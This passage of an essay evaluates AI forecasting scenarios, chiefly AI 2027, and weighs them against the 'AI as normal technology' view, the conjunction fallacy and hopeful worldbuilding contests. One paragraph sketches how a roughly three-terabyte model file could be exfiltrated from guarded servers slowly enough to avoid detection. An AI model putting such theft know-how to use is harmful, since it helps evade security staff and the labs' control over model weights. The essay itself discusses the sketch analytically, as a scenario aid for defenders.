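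The grading led to changes in the plot as well as the dates. Several companies turned out to be nearly level, so the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a new story in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. A forecaster can simply replace a wrong number, but a scenario writer also has to consider what else in the story depended on it.

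### AI as normal technology

The best-known opposing view, "AI as Normal Technology", also appeared in April 2025. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products from it, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. Faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the other two. When factories first bought electric motors, many simply replaced their steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators insist on caution.

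The missing protest and the unspectacular stock market fit this view better than they fit AI 2027. James Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer whom Newsroom America cites, observed that predictions about the models had been good but predictions about their economic effects had been wrong. But most of AI 2027's decisive events happen inside one company before the public hears of them. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent those events, so it can't settle the disagreement.

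Evidence from inside the companies matters more, but it is poor. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed relied heavily on information from the company, including staff guesses. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In a later study, too few programmers were willing to work without AI.

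Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. The tie between professional forecasters and bots in the summer of 2026 is barely consistent with this. In a list of shared views published in late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with several of AI 2027's writers that sufficiently strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon.

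### Ten likely steps

A scenario's weakness is that every step must happen for the whole story to come true. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of coming true. Adding details lowers this chance, even though it makes the story feel more believable.

Professional forecasters also make the mistake of rating a detailed scenario as more likely than one of the events in it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting conference how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, but the second group's average estimate was more than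 three times as high. The invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

AI 2027 has many more than ten details, and its writers know that this makes the full scenario unlikely. In *50*, an episode of an AI safety podcast, Lifland told Filan (2026) that the team thought the particular goals they gave their AI were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. No other specific goal would have been likely either.

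Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him an even chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chances at the fourth should rise. People who multiply steps also tend to forget that there may be other routes to the same result.

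A story that is wrong as a whole can still get most of its predictions right. If ten independent predictions are each 80% likely, there is a 68% chance that at least eight of them come true. A failed prediction matters more when more of the story depends on it. AI 2027 would hardly change without its protest, but if AI never greatly speeds up AI research, almost everything after early 2027 fails too. A count of correct predictions, such as 27 out of 53, gives both failures the same weight.

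The writers mainly defend scenarios by arguing that working through details exposes problems that a probability can hide. Someone could put a 30% chance on China stealing an advanced model without considering how. To write its scenario, the AI Futures Project had to work out how thieves could get a file of about three terabytes out of a guarded building. In their version, an insider's access opens about 25 servers, and each leaks around 100 gigabytes, slowly enough to avoid an obvious jump in traffic. At just under a gigabyte a second per server, this takes a couple of minutes. The calculation shows that the size of the file is no great obstacle and helps security staff know what to look for, though it doesn't show that such a theft will happen.

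Internal consistency is weak evidence that a scenario is true, however. Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams is as consistent as his Singularity, and they can't both happen. We can rule out an inconsistent scenario, but only symptoms can help us choose between consistent ones, and forecasters can assign probabilities to those symptoms. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, gives a 26% chance that automated research will produce an unusually fast year of AI progress by the end of 2027. This is close to the central claim of AI 2027, but it leaves out the story's spies and committee.

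### Starting from a good ending

Some scenario writers describe a future without asking how likely it is. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of the world in 2045. The rules specified that AGI had existed for at least five years, technology was advancing rapidly, and there had been no major war or other global catastrophe. They also specified that the United States, the European Union and China were in an uneasy balance of power, and that the future looked bright. Entrants had to supply a timeline from 2022, two short stories about a day in someone's life, a piece of art or other media, and answers to a list of questions, including how their world had kept AGI safe.

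"Peace Through Prophecy", by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, which won a second prize, describes communities that govern themselves better by using prediction markets and new ways of voting, with help from AI. The "prophecy" comes largely from the markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Much of the story is therefore about institutions that people could try without AGI.

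The rules pushed writers in this direction. If AGI has existed for five years and ordinary people still lead lives that a short story can describe, something must have stopped it from becoming one of Vinge's incomprehensible minds, or made it use its abilities gently. Novelists invent devices like the Zones of Thought to limit AI, but the entrants had to find a treaty, an institution or a technical method that might work in the real world. An entry can show what would have to go right, but not how likely that is, because the organizers required a good outcome.

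The hopeful ending of AI 2027 was harder to write than the other one because it had to follow from the same dangerous starting point. "AI 2040: Plan A" made a fresh attempt in 2026. In it, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work. Even this slower future is strange, with only 8% of Americans in paid jobs by the mid-2030s. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A recommends such a deal, whereas AI 2027 was presented purely as a prediction.

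Vinge listed "preventing the future" as one possible use of a scenario, which makes a scenario's accuracy harder to grade. Millions of people have read AI 2027, including US Vice President JD Vance. If it helped persuade governments to slow AI development, its worst ending would not happen, and anyone tracking its predictions would have to mark that ending as a miss.
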